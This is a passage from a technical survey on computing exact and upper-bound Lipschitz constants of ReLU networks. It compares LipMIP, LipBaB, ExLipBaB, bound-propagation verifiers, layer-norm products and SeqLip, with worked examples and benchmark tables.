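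At a kink, the Jacobian should be replaced by the generalized Jacobian, the set of Jacobians of the pieces that meet there and all their weighted averages. For the identity function, this set contains only the number 1. A weighted average of matrices can't have a larger norm than every matrix being averaged, so kinks never raise the Lipschitz constant. However, the chain rule may return matrices outside the generalized Jacobian at a kink, which can make the computed constant too large.

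Jordan and Dimakis proved that this can't happen if the network is in general position. A network with d inputs is in general position if, for any k units, the inputs at which all k receive exactly zero form a finite union of flat-sided pieces of dimension d − k, or there are no such inputs. In particular, no input may give zero to more than d units. The identity example violates this condition because it has one input and both units receive zero at x = 0. The network f satisfies it because any two of its three lines cross at a point and no point lies on all three.

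The condition works because, in general position, an input where k units receive zero touches exactly 2ᵏ linear pieces, one for each on/off combination of those units. So whatever states the solver chooses at a kink, some neighbouring piece has that pattern. In the identity example, only two pieces meet at the kink, with patterns 10 and 01, so the solver's choice of 00 matches neither piece.

Random weights and biases give a network in general position with probability 1, because the exceptions have measure zero. Deliberate structure can still produce an exception. For example, if a network has no biases, every unit receives zero at x = 0, so a network with more units than inputs is never in general position. If the region also contains the origin, every pattern is feasible there, so the solver returns the free-pattern bound.

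A reviewer of Jordan and Dimakis's paper asked how to check whether a given network is in general position, and suggested that one might have to add noise to the weights. Noise does restore general position, but the program's answer may still be wrong for the original network. For example, if we replace ReLU(−x) in the identity with ReLU(−x − δ) for a small positive δ, both units are off between −δ and 0. The slope there really is 2, so the program's answer is correct for the new network, but it is still wrong for the original.

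Sbihi and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a margin, which requires every unit's incoming value to be at least a small distance from zero. The program gives an upper bound on the constant without the margin and a lower bound with it, because every pattern the margin allows belongs to a real piece. The two bounds agree for any network in general position if the margin is small enough. The bounds differ for ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x), which equals x − 1. The upper bound is 2, and the lower bound is 1, which is the exact constant.

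A margin that is too large can exclude the steepest piece. The function ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) rises with slope 1 between −1 and 1 and is flat elsewhere. If every incoming value must be more than 1 away from zero, the program excludes the whole rising piece and returns 0 instead of 1.

### How the fast methods compare with the exact constant

Before LipMIP, researchers could compare estimates of the constant only with one another. Jordan and Dimakis measured the error of seven other methods against the exact value for the ∞-norm, in two settings:

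- **MNIST.** They trained 20 networks to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7. Each had 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 20 units and two outputs. The regions were balls of radius 0.1 in the ∞-norm around random centres, with 20 balls per network.
- **Synthetic data.** They trained another 20 networks on 2,000 random points with ten coordinates. The main text gives the hidden layers as 20, 30 and 20 units, and the appendix as 20, 30 and 30. The region was the whole unit cube.

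All runs used a desktop computer, and the solver, Gurobi, had at most two threads. The errors are averages relative to LipMIP's answer.

| Method | Result | MNIST time | MNIST error | Synthetic time | Synthetic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest slope at 1,000 random points | lower bound | 0.33 s | −42% | 0.30 s | −33% |
| CLEVER | estimate | 20.6 s | −37% | 1.8 s | +28% |
| LipMIP | exact | 69 ± 70 s | 0 | 39 ± 35 s | 0 |
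| LipLP | upper bound | 0.23 s | +39% | 0.03 s | +362% |
| FastLip | upper bound | 0.002 s | +63% | 0.001 s | +388% |
| LipSDP | upper bound | 20.6 s | +114% | 2.7 s | +39% |
| SeqLip | estimate | 0.02 s | +120% | 0.02 s | +99% |
| Product of layer norms | upper bound | under 0.001 s | +213% | under 0.001 s | +997% |

The standard deviation of LipMIP's running time is about as large as the mean, so the time for one network is a poor predictor of the time for another, even when they have the same shape.

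The ranking of the upper bounds changes with the region. LipLP and FastLip depend on the bounds for each unit, so they do well in the small MNIST balls, where those bounds are narrow, and badly on the unit cube. LipSDP bounds the global constant, so it does not benefit from a small region. On the unit cube, it is the tightest upper bound in the table.

The comparison also puts LipSDP, SeqLip and the product of layer norms at a disadvantage because they were designed for the 2-norm. Jordan and Dimakis converted their results to the ∞-norm by multiplying them by the square root of the number of inputs (28 for MNIST). This conversion is valid, but it is tight only when all the gradient entries have the same size. The errors therefore include both the looseness of each method and the looseness added by the conversion.

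In another MNIST experiment with the 1-norm, LipSDP's error was more than 16,000%. According to the paper, this result also includes the factor of 28. The factor isn't needed there, because the largest entry of a gradient never exceeds its Euclidean length. Without it, the error would be about 480%.

Another reviewer of Jordan and Dimakis questioned whether LipLP has any advantage over FastLip, which is much faster and nearly as accurate. The 1-norm experiments support this doubt because LipLP and FastLip had the same average error in every setting, for example 43% on MNIST balls of radius 0.1. LipLP does give a tighter bound for f on the middle box, 1.75 compared with 2 from intervals alone, but f is only one small network.

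Stopping the solver early gives a valid upper bound but saves little time unless the allowed gap is large. On random networks with 16 inputs and two hidden layers of 16 units, computing the exact constant took 363 seconds on average. Stopping once the solver's upper and lower bounds were within 10% of each other took 356 seconds. Allowing a gap of 100% cut the time to 133 seconds, but the resulting upper bound was 92% too high. On the synthetic networks, a 10% gap reduced the time from 60 to 51 seconds.

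The exact values also show how training affects the constant. Jordan and Dimakis computed the constant of a network with two inputs and 80 hidden units during training, and it rose under every training method they tried. Training on adversarial examples kept it lowest. Penalising large squared weights made it higher than using no penalty, although one might expect the penalty to reduce it. These results come from one small architecture and one synthetic dataset, so they may not hold in general. The absolute errors of the fast estimates grew during training, so those estimates would have been a poor basis for these comparisons.

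### Later work and the size of the networks

Most of the later mixed-integer work concerns controllers. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2021) studies networks that imitate model predictive control, a method that chooses each action by solving an optimisation problem at every time step. The network runs much faster, but its errors could make the system unstable. The paper proves that the system converges to its target if the largest error and the error's Lipschitz constant are both small enough.

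The error is the network's output minus the original controller's. Both functions are piecewise linear, so the error is too. One mixed-integer program can describe the slopes of both functions and maximise the norm of the difference between those slopes, without listing the pieces of either function. Listing the pieces of the original controller took more than an hour in four of the six test cases.

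The test systems had two to four masses connected by springs. Computing the Lipschitz constant of the error on a laptop took 0.8 to 43 seconds for four networks of 41 to 62 units, counting the outputs. It took 278 seconds for a network with 73 units in two hidden layers and 1,371 seconds for one with 63 units in three. These two were also the only cases in which the constant was too large to guarantee convergence. *Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations* (2022) applies the same approach to other piecewise-linear controllers, again for the 1-norm and the ∞-norm.

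Tighter bounds on the units can help the method handle larger networks, because they strengthen the relaxation and fix more of the on/off variables in advance. *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024) uses them for controllers, but to study the worst-case error and the set of reachable states rather than the Lipschitz constant. The Lipschitz program also needs good bounds on the derivatives, so the gains may not fully carry over.

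The largest network in these mixed-integer Lipschitz computations is still the 100-class classifier of Jordan and Dimakis, which has 120 hidden units and was analyzed over a small input region. Enumeration reached 1,064 units on the aircraft-taxiing network, but that network has only two inputs. Mixed-integer programming is more useful when there are many inputs. LipMIP took about a minute to compute the constant over small balls in input space for MNIST networks with 784 inputs and 60 hidden units.

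According to *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026), only two earlier methods, LipMIP and LipBaB, computed exact constants for networks not specially constructed for the purpose. Both accept only ReLU networks. One can rewrite many other piecewise-linear units as combinations of ReLUs, but this makes the network larger and the computation much slower. LipBaB works for any p-norm, including the 2-norm that LipMIP can't express, because it splits the input region and computes a matrix norm on each part.

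## Exact computation by branch and bound

LipBaB (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021), a method for ReLU networks, uses interval arithmetic to bound the Jacobian on each part of the input region. It keeps splitting only the parts that could still contain a steeper piece. ExLipBaB (Splittgerber, 2026) extends the method to other piecewise-linear units.

### How the search works

The search starts with the whole input region as a single part and goes through these steps:

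1. Find the units that are undecided on the part.
2. Compute an interval for every entry of the Jacobian. This gives an upper bound on the slope anywhere in the part.
3. Take the part with the largest upper bound and split it along the boundary of an undecided unit. Bound the two new parts in the same way.
4. If a new part has no undecided units, it is a single linear piece and its slope is exact. Keep a record of the steepest exact slope so far, and discard every part whose upper bound is no larger.
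5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no remaining upper bound exceeds the steepest exact slope, which is then the Lipschitz constant.

The simplest way to find the undecided units is to pass intervals through the network, but intervals don't record when two values depend on the same input. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and two units, both always on, output x + 1 and x + 2. A unit in the next layer that computes (x + 2) − (x + 1) − 1/2 always receives 1/2. Interval arithmetic treats the x in each bracket as a separate variable and gives a range from −1/2 to 3/2, so the unit looks undecided.

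LipBaB uses symbolic propagation, which means it carries the formulas forward and simplifies them before computing a range. The output of an undecided unit is not a linear function of x, so LipBaB introduces a new variable that covers the unit's possible outputs and uses it in the formulas for later layers.

To bound the Jacobian, LipBaB multiplies out W_ℓ D_(ℓ−1) W_(ℓ−1) ⋯ D₁ W₁ with the interval [0, 1] as the diagonal entry for each undecided unit. It then replaces each interval in the product with its largest absolute value to get a matrix U, and computes the p-norm of U. No Jacobian J in the part can have a larger p-norm than U. If we replace the entries of the vector that J stretches most with their absolute values, its length stays the same, and U stretches the new vector at least as much as J stretched the original.

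This bound can be loose. In the double tent map T(T(x)) on [0, 1], the derivative of T lies between −2 and 2 and reaches the output through two second-layer units with weights 2 and −4, both undecided. Interval arithmetic treats the two copies of the derivative as unrelated and gives a bound of 2 · 2 + 4 · 2 = 12, while the true constant is 4. Splitting at x = 1/2 fixes the derivative at 2 on one half and −2 on the other, which lowers the bound to 4 on both. One more split produces pieces with slopes 4 and −4, and the search ends.

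LipBaB always splits on a unit in the first layer that still has undecided units. All earlier layers have a fixed pattern, so the unit's incoming value is affine in x and its boundary is a hyperplane. The boundary of a deeper unit could bend, and the resulting parts would then no longer be polyhedra.

A split often settles other units too. LipBaB checks them one by one with linear programs until it finds a unit that is on for some inputs in the part and off for others. If the search returns to this part, it splits on that unit, so both halves contain some inputs. The search therefore creates at most 2p − 1 parts for a region with p linear pieces, including the parts it later splits. For a global constant, the search starts with no inequalities and every unit undecided.

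### What an unfinished search gives

As in the on-demand splitting of Duan and colleagues, the Lipschitz constant always lies between the steepest exact slope found so far and the largest upper bound over the remaining parts. Discarding parts doesn't change this, because no slope in them exceeds the steepest one already found. The upper bound never rises, because deciding a unit replaces its interval [0, 1] with 0 or 1, and narrower intervals can't give a wider product.

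A user can therefore choose a factor k and stop the search once the upper bound is at most k times the lower bound. The upper bound can be used for a security guarantee as soon as the first part has been through step 2.

Rounding can weaken these guarantees. The linear-programming solver in LipBaB has a tolerance of 10⁻⁷, and Bhowmick and colleagues warn that in very rare cases it may accept a pattern that no input produces. The reported constant can then be larger than the exact value, though an overestimate is still safe to use in a security guarantee.

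### The search on the seven-piece network

The gradient of the example network f is (a₁ + a₂ − a₃, a₁ − a₂). With all three units undecided, the first entry lies between −1 and 2 and the second between −1 and 1. The first bound on the global constant is therefore √(2² + 1²) = √5, about 2.24. This is even larger than the value of 2 from trying all eight patterns, because the interval method bounds each entry separately and no pattern gives both entries their largest absolute value at once.

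Splitting on the third unit and then on the first gives these parts:

| Part | First entry | Second entry | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plane | −1 to 2 | −1 to 1 | √5 |
| Third unit on | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | √2 |
| Third unit off | 0 to 2 | −1 to 1 | √5 |
| Third off, first on | 1 | 1 | √2 (exact) |
| Third off, first off | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 | √2 |

In the fourth row, x₁ < −1 and x₁ + x₂ > 0, so x₂ > 1 and the second unit must be off. The part is therefore a single piece, with pattern 100 and slope exactly √2. No other part has a larger upper bound, so the constant is √2. The search made two splits and evaluated one of the seven pieces. It never computed the gradient of the impossible pattern 110, because after the second split, any part where the search had not yet ruled out that pattern had an upper bound of at most √2.

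The order of the splits matters. ExLipBaB takes the first undecided unit in index order, so it would split on the first unit, which gives a bound of √2 on the "off" side and √5 on the "on" side. It would then split the "on" side on the second unit. Where both units are on, the third must be on too, which gives the piece 111 with slope 1. Where the second is off, the bound is √2.

At this point, the constant lies between 1 and √2. A user who accepts a factor of 1.5 could stop here, but an exact answer takes at least one more split, on the third unit, to reach a piece with slope √2. Two parts are tied at √2, and if the search first picks the one without that piece, it needs four splits in all. Splitting on the first unit and then the third would have taken only two, but the search follows the index order and splits on the second unit before the third.

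### First tests of LipBaB

Bhowmick and colleagues tested LipBaB on four small networks. The first classifies iris flowers from four measurements, each between 0 and 1. The others classify synthetic points with ten coordinates, each between 0 and 0.1. The table gives the results for the 2-norm. Its third column shows the upper bound once the search had guaranteed that this bound was within a factor of 2 of the exact constant.

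| Layer sizes | First bound | Within a factor of 2 | Exact constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 5, 3 | 8.81 (0.02 s) | 7.10 (0.07 s) | 6.77 (0.09 s) |
| 10, 15, 10, 3 | 13.0 (0.05 s) | 10.7 (0.16 s) | 9.53 (0.28 s) |
| 10, 20, 15, 10, 3 | 102 (0.07 s) | 56.0 (1.8 s) | 40.1 (3.4 s) |
| 10, 30, 30, 30, 3 | 140 (0.2 s) | 30.7 (19 s) | 19.5 (79 s) |

The first bound is 1.3 times the exact constant for the smallest network and 7.2 times for the largest, so it gets looser as the networks grow. Accepting a bound within a factor of 2 of the exact constant reduces the computation time on the largest network by three quarters. The 1-norm and ∞-norm computations took somewhat less time on that network, 56 and 60 seconds respectively.

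### What ExLipBaB adds

ExLipBaB accepts any layer that computes a continuous piecewise-linear function. Each unit has a list of polyhedra on which its output is affine, instead of just two states, on and off. A MaxPool unit, which outputs the largest of its inputs, has one polyhedron for each input that could be the largest. GroupSort sorts its inputs within groups and has one polyhedron for each possible order, which means two for groups of two and 24 for groups of four. A split creates one new part for every polyhedron that overlaps the current part, so it can produce more than two parts. The input and output norms can also be different p-norms.

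Sorting makes the interval bounds looser. For a pair of values, GroupSort either keeps the order or swaps it, which corresponds to one of two matrices:

(1 0; 0 1) or (0 1; 1 0).

If the order is undecided, ExLipBaB records the smallest and largest value of each entry, which makes all four entries [0, 1]. The resulting interval matrix also contains the all-ones matrix, which has 2-norm 2, while the two matrices that can actually occur have norm 1. This probably explains why the first bound was about four times the exact constant for a small GroupSort network trained on wine data, but less than three times for the ReLU network of the same shape.

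As a check, Splittgerber ran ExLipBaB on the four networks above and reproduced the constants to more than ten decimals in all three norms. He then computed global constants for networks trained on three standard datasets to predict the age of abalone, the quality of wine and the demand for rental bikes. These runs used the 2-norm and a desktop computer, and the GroupSort networks sorted in pairs.

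| Data | Layer sizes | Units | First bound | Exact constant | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 9, 16, 16, 1 | ReLU | 15.2 | 11.21 | 21 s |
| Abalone | 9, 16, 16, 1 | GroupSort | 8.92 | 4.49 | 358 s |
| Wine | 11, 12, 12, 1 | ReLU | 4.78 | 1.74 | 37 s |
| Wine | 11, 12, 12, 1 | GroupSort | 11.1 | 2.79 | 2.4 s |
| Wine | 11, 24, 24, 1 | ReLU | – | – | unfinished after 12 hours |
| Wine | 11, 24, 24, 1 | GroupSort | 25.3 | 4.23 | 377 s |
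| Bike sharing | 13, 20, 16, 8, 3 | ReLU | 20,846 | 10,802 | 39,283 s |
| Bike sharing | 13, 20, 16, 8, 3 | GroupSort | 58,484 | – | unfinished after 24 hours |

The longest completed run, on a network with only 44 hidden units, took about 11 hours. Tiny networks trained on the absolute-value function took 0.03 seconds. The exact values also showed that a LipSDP result was below the true constant, and so was not a valid upper bound.

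### What drives the cost

Network size alone doesn't explain these times. The computation took 21 seconds for the abalone ReLU network, which has 32 hidden units, and 37 seconds for the wine network, which has 24. Splittgerber suggests that a more complicated dataset divides the input space into more pieces. But for the GroupSort networks on the same two datasets, abalone took longer, at 358 seconds compared with 2.4 for wine. The table has only one trained network per row, so it can't separate the effect of the data from chance differences between networks.

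The size of the input region has a clearer effect. Splittgerber restricted all 11 inputs of the larger GroupSort wine network to the same range:

| Range of each input | Local constant | Time |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 3.32 | 5.1 s |
| −0.2 to 0.2 | 3.61 | 40 s |
| −0.4 to 0.4 | 4.12 | 136 s |
| −1 to 1 | 4.23 | 365 s |
| Unrestricted | 4.23 | 377 s |

Doubling the range from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the volume of the box by 2¹¹ = 2,048, but the running time by only about eight. The time hardly changes beyond a range of 1, so for this network the box from −1 to 1 is already almost as hard as the whole space.

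The amount of computation also depends on how soon the upper bounds become tight. The ten-layer tent map on [0, 1], whose 1,024 pieces all have slopes of size 1,024, is an extreme case. LipBaB must prove that no piece is steeper, but its first bound is 2 · 6⁹, about 20 million, because each layer after the first multiplies the interval by 6. Each split that decides the next layer reduces that layer's factor from 6 to 2, so the bound on a part stays above 1,024 until the first nine layers are decided. Deciding them everywhere takes 511 splits, and one more split produces a pair of exact pieces. Listing every piece the same way would take 1,023 splits, so branch and bound avoids only about half of them.

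Starting with a good lower bound wouldn't reduce the number of splits. The search always splits the part with the largest upper bound, so it must split every part whose upper bound exceeds the true constant. Parts with smaller upper bounds are never split and only take up memory.

Splittgerber's experiments are consistent with this. The original LipBaB starts with a lower bound of zero, while ExLipBaB can start with the steepest slope found at a set of sample points. For the small ReLU wine network, sampling five million points took 2.65 seconds and gave a lower bound of 1.677, close to the exact constant of 1.74. This sharply reduced the number of stored parts but did not change the number of iterations. For the larger GroupSort network, sampling gave a bound of only 1.629, while the exact constant is 4.23, and removed just one stored part.

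To reduce the number of splits, a method needs tighter upper bounds or a better choice of which unit to split on. Researchers in robustness verification have worked on both.

### Could verification solvers do the same job faster?

A robustness verifier tries to prove that a network's output stays within given limits for every input in a region. The leading tools also use branch and bound, but they bound the parts with linear functions instead of intervals and process many of them at once on a graphics processor. One of these tools, α,β-CROWN, came first in the 2026 verification competition, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The competition's test networks include image classifiers with millions of parameters, while the largest network in the ExLipBaB table has fewer than a thousand.

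*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applies these techniques to the Jacobian for the ∞-norm. Its main improvement is a tighter bound on the product aJ, where J is the derivative arriving at an undecided unit and a is the unit's state. If J lies between −8 and 8, interval arithmetic gives only the bound aJ ≤ 8. But aJ is also at most J/2 + 4, and the J/2 term can cancel against other terms. Shi and colleagues prove that no other linear upper bound on aJ is as tight.

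For the double tent map, the linear bound gives the exact Lipschitz constant without any splits. On [0, 1], T(x) is never negative, so the first unit of the second layer is always on. Let d be the derivative of the output with respect to T(x), which lies between −2 and 2, and let a be the state of the second unit in the first layer. The slope of the whole network is then 2d − 4ad. Interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately and gives 4 + 8 = 12. The linear bound replaces −4ad with at most 4 − 2d, so the slope is at most 4. The same argument gives a lower bound of −4.

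Shi and colleagues also choose their splits more carefully. For each undecided unit, they estimate how much looseness its linear bounds add to the final result, then split on the unit with the highest estimate, whichever layer it is in. They compared their method with LipBaB on networks with 16 inputs and on MNIST digits. The MNIST values are averages over 100 test images, and all values are upper bounds.

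| Network | LipBaB | Linear bounds, no splits | Linear bounds with splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 inputs, layers of 64 units | 30.6 (63 s) | 17.5 (6 s) | 16.3 (14 s) |
| 16 inputs, layers of 128 units | 73.7 (61 s) | 35.7 (7 s) | 28.7 (60 s) |
| MNIST, fully connected | 948 (63 s) | 688 (5 s) | 397 (52 s) |
| MNIST, convolutional | no result | 5,473 (8 s) | 5,459 (60 s) |

On all three fully connected networks, the linear bounds without splitting were tighter than the bounds LipBaB reached after about a minute of splitting. Adding splitting tightened the linear bound a great deal more on the fully connected MNIST network, but by only 0.3% on the convolutional one. Shi and colleagues turned splitting off for their larger image networks to save time.

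LipBaB was still the better choice on the smallest network in the comparison, which had 32 units per layer. It found the exact constant, 12.13, in 2.9 seconds, while LipMIP took 16 seconds. The linear bounds without splits gave 12.28 after 7 seconds. LipBaB's unfinished runs were also more useful than LipMIP's. On the fully connected MNIST network, LipMIP's average upper bound after two minutes was 14,219, more than four times the product of the layer norms.

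*Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) states that the method of Shi and colleagues is nearly as tight as mixed-integer programming. The comparison supports this for the smallest network, but LipMIP ran out of time on the larger ones, so the gap between the method's bounds and the exact constant is unknown for those networks.

The method would also need changes before it could compute exact constants. When it splits on a unit, it fixes that unit's state and leaves the ranges of the others unchanged. In the example network f, fixing the three units one at a time would never rule out the impossible pattern 110, so the final bound could stay too high even with every unit fixed. LipBaB avoids this by solving linear programs, which are slow and hard to run in large batches. The β-CROWN component of α,β-CROWN uses the inequalities from earlier splits when it computes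 bounds, so it might replace many of those linear programs.

Some of the software for this already exists. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that this verifier can bound any function built from supported elementary operations, including expressions with Jacobians, and can process tens of thousands of parts at once. It tries to prove that such a function is positive throughout a box. To test whether the Lipschitz constant is below c, one could give it the function c minus the norm of the Jacobian. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) computes linear bounds on a network's Jacobian over many regions in parallel to check safety conditions for controllers.

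Another option would be to compare function values directly. VNN-LIB 2.0, the new format for verification questions, allows several copies of a network in one question, so one could ask whether any two inputs satisfy |f(x) − f(y)| > c‖x − y‖. But two copies double the number of undecided units. Both sides are also zero where x = y, so even slightly loose bounds would prevent a proof for nearby inputs. Bounding the Jacobian avoids both problems.

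An exact Lipschitz constant is also harder to prove than a typical robustness property. To prove robustness, a verifier can discard a part as soon as its bound clears a fixed threshold, often by a wide margin. For the exact constant, the threshold is the constant itself, so the bounds have no margin on the steepest pieces and very little on those nearly as steep. Graphics processors make each split faster, but the number of splits can still grow exponentially with the number of undecided units.

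Newer verification techniques try to reduce that number. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN can now cut away the portion of a part where the property already holds and continue with the rest. This reduced the total running time by more than half on one set of control problems. A Lipschitz version could cut away inputs where the slope can't exceed the steepest slope found so far. A good lower bound would then reduce the number of splits, which it doesn't do in ExLipBaB.

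The verifier in *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) searches for an input with the worst possible output and favours splits that agree with the activation pattern of the best candidate found so far. This tightened the bounds faster than a standard splitting rule on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. For the Lipschitz constant, the pattern of the steepest known piece could guide the splitting in the same way. In the example network f, that pattern is 100, which differs from the impossible 110 only in the second unit.

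## Bounds from layer norms, and networks built to make them tight

All the exact methods have to distinguish at least some linear pieces. The oldest upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, which Szegedy and his co-workers used in their study of adversarial examples, is the product of the norms of the weight matrices, which can be computed without considering the pieces. This is quick even for a large network, but the bound can be more than a thousand times too large.

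### The product of layer norms

If one function multiplies distances by at most K₁ and the next by at most K₂, the two in sequence multiply them by at most K₁K₂. An affine layer sends x and y to points that differ by W(x − y), so its Lipschitz constant is the operator norm ‖W‖. A layer of ReLUs never moves two points further apart, because max(0, a) and max(0, b) differ by no more than a and b do. For a ReLU network this gives

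L(f) ≤ ‖W_ℓ‖ · ‖W_(ℓ−1)‖ ⋯ ‖W₁‖.

In the example network f, the columns of W₁ are (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 0). They are perpendicular, so W₁ stretches the x₁ direction by √3 and the x₂ direction by √2, and its 2-norm is √3. The output weights (1, 1, −1) also have length √3, so the product of the two layer norms is 3, while the exact constant is √2. Relative to the exact constant, the product is even larger in the other norms, at 3 against 1 for the 1-norm and 6 against 2 for the ∞-norm.

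AutoLip, the version by Scaman and Virmaux, works for any function that software can differentiate automatically. It bounds the result of one operation at a time. For each value the operation uses, it multiplies that value's bound by the largest possible partial derivative with respect to it, then adds up these products. For a layer that adds its input to its output, x + g(x), this gives the bound 1 + L(g). For an ordinary chain of layers, AutoLip reduces to the product above.

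### Computing each norm

For the 1-norm and the ∞-norm, a layer's norm is the largest column sum and the largest row sum of absolute weights, respectively. For the 2-norm, it is the largest singular value, usually found with the power method. This method starts with any vector v, multiplies it by W and then by Wᵀ, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round increases the relative size of v's component along the direction that W stretches most, so v turns towards that direction and the length of Wv approaches the norm.

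For W₁, the starting direction (1, 1) becomes (3, 2), then (9, 4), then (27, 8). The estimate rises from 1.58 at the start to 1.64 after one round and 1.727 after five. The exact norm is √3 ≈ 1.732.

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of an image, and its matrix W is too large to write out. Scaman and Virmaux instead compute the vector WᵀWv by applying automatic differentiation to the layer, since this vector is the gradient of ½‖Wv‖².

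The power method approaches the norm from below, because a matrix cannot stretch a unit vector by more than the matrix's norm. Brau and colleagues warn that stopping early therefore gives an underestimate, which makes the certified radius too large. They describe a formal check that found exploitable errors in one certifier's reference code. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius.

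Gram iteration approaches the largest singular value from above instead. It replaces W with WᵀW, which squares every singular value, and repeats this several times. At each stage it computes the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, which is never smaller than the matrix's largest singular value, and takes roots to undo the squaring. Every result is therefore an upper bound on the largest singular value of W, even if the iteration stops early. For W₁ the results are 2.24, 1.90, 1.77 and 1.74.

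### Where the slack comes from

The product is exact only if each activation layer turns the previous matrix's most stretched output into the direction that the next matrix stretches most. In f, the matrix W₁ stretches (1, 0) most and sends it to (1, 1, 1), while the output weights stretch (1, 1, −1) most. The activation layer would have to flip the sign of the third component, but a ReLU can only leave each component of a direction unchanged or set it to zero.

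Switching the third unit off gives (1, 1, 0) and a slope of 2, the largest of any pattern, reachable or not. So misalignment accounts for the difference between 3 and 2. The difference between 2 and √2 arises because this pattern, 110, is unreachable.

*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains the slack in the same way. The product is valid for every activation function with Lipschitz constant 1, so it makes no use of the fact that ReLU slopes lie between 0 and 1. Replacing the ReLUs in f with absolute values, whose slopes are 1 and −1, gives

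|x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + 1|.

This function equals −3x₁ − 1 inside the triangle with corners (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Its gradient there has norm 3, so the product bound is exact for these units.

### SeqLip

To take the slopes into account, Scaman and Virmaux start from the free-pattern bound, the largest Jacobian norm when every unit's slope may be anything from 0 to 1. Trying all patterns of a whole network takes too long, so their method, SeqLip, handles one activation layer at a time:

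1. Write each weight matrix as W = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal (they preserve lengths) and Σ is diagonal and holds the singular values.
2. Divide the Jacobian product into one factor for each activation layer. A matrix between two activation layers contributes the square root of its Σ to the factor on either side.
3. For each factor, find the on/off pattern that makes its norm largest.
4. Multiply these largest norms.

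For three hidden layers of 20 units, this means trying 3 · 2²⁰ patterns, about three million, instead of 2⁶⁰. For wider layers, Scaman and Virmaux search by gradient ascent, which came within 1% of the true maximum wherever they could check. But gradient ascent can stop at a pattern that isn't the best, so the result is no longer a guaranteed upper bound. The guarantee is also lost when they keep only the 200 largest singular values of a very large layer.

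SeqLip never exceeds the product of layer norms. For f, which has a single hidden layer, SeqLip has only one factor and equals the free-pattern bound of 2.

How much it can improve the bound depends on how much more each matrix stretches one direction than the others. Suppose that every matrix has one singular value far above the rest, and that the corresponding singular vectors u and v on the two sides of an activation layer are random unit vectors. The activation layer then multiplies the bound by the largest value of |σ₁u₁v₁ + ⋯ + σₙuₙvₙ|, with each σ between 0 and 1. Keeping all the terms of one sign and removing the others gives this largest value. It tends to 1/π as the layers get wider, so each activation layer reduces the bound by a factor of about π. Four activation layers would reduce it by a factor of about 97.

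### The gap on trained networks

Scaman and Virmaux trained networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer to fit a smooth random surface. With only two inputs, a fine grid search for the steepest slope comes very close to the exact constant. Their layer counts include the output layer, so the last network in the table has nine hidden layers.

| Layers | Product | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
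| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

From four to seven layers, the product grew ninefold while the steepest slope hardly changed. At ten layers, the product was about 1,100 times too large and SeqLip about 140 times. SeqLip improved on the product by a factor of 7.8, far short of the idealised π⁹, or about 30,000. Trained matrices have several large singular values, and the directions they stretch most aren't independent.

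For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the product of layer norms was 36.2 million and SeqLip gave 5.45 million. For a ten-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST, the product was 4.5 million and SeqLip gave 820,000. The steepest slope the search found in the MNIST network was 108, so its exact constant could lie almost anywhere between 108 and those estimates.

Splittgerber's exact constants from 2026 allow a direct comparison, though only for small networks with two or three hidden layers:

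| Data | Units | Product | Exact constant | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | ReLU | 14.27 | 11.21 | 1.3 |
| Abalone | GroupSort | 10.41 | 4.49 | 2.3 |
| Wine, 12 units per layer | ReLU | 5.86 | 1.74 | 3.4 |
| Wine, 12 units per layer | GroupSort | 3.78 | 2.79 | 1.4 |
| Wine, 24 units per layer | GroupSort | 6.10 | 4.23 | 1.4 |
| Bike sharing | ReLU | 30,848 | 10,802 | 2.9 |

These ratios are modest because the networks are shallow. No exact method can handle a modern image classifier, so the true gap for such a network is unknown.

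On three of the four GroupSort networks that Splittgerber tested, the product was also tighter than the interval bound from which ExLipBaB starts its search. On the bike-sharing data, the product was 13,145 and the interval bound was 58,484. The product takes almost no time to compute, so a solver could start from the smaller of the two bounds.

### Building layers with norm 1

One can also constrain a network during training so that every layer has norm at most 1. The product of the layer norms is then at most 1, and so is the network's Lipschitz constant, however deep the network is. Multiplying the output by K changes the bound to K.

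Dividing each matrix by its largest singular value, a method called spectral normalisation, meets this requirement but leaves the other singular values below 1. Every layer then shrinks most directions, and the network may be much flatter than the bound allows. An orthogonal matrix has only singular values of 1. It stretches all directions equally, so two orthogonal layers can't be misaligned. There are several ways to keep a matrix orthogonal during training:

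- **Penalty.** The training objective includes a term that grows as WᵀW moves away from the identity matrix. The result is only close to orthogonal, so the norm can slightly exceed 1.
- **Björck iteration.** Before each use, the program replaces W with W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)) a few times. This changes a singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2. For example, 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999.
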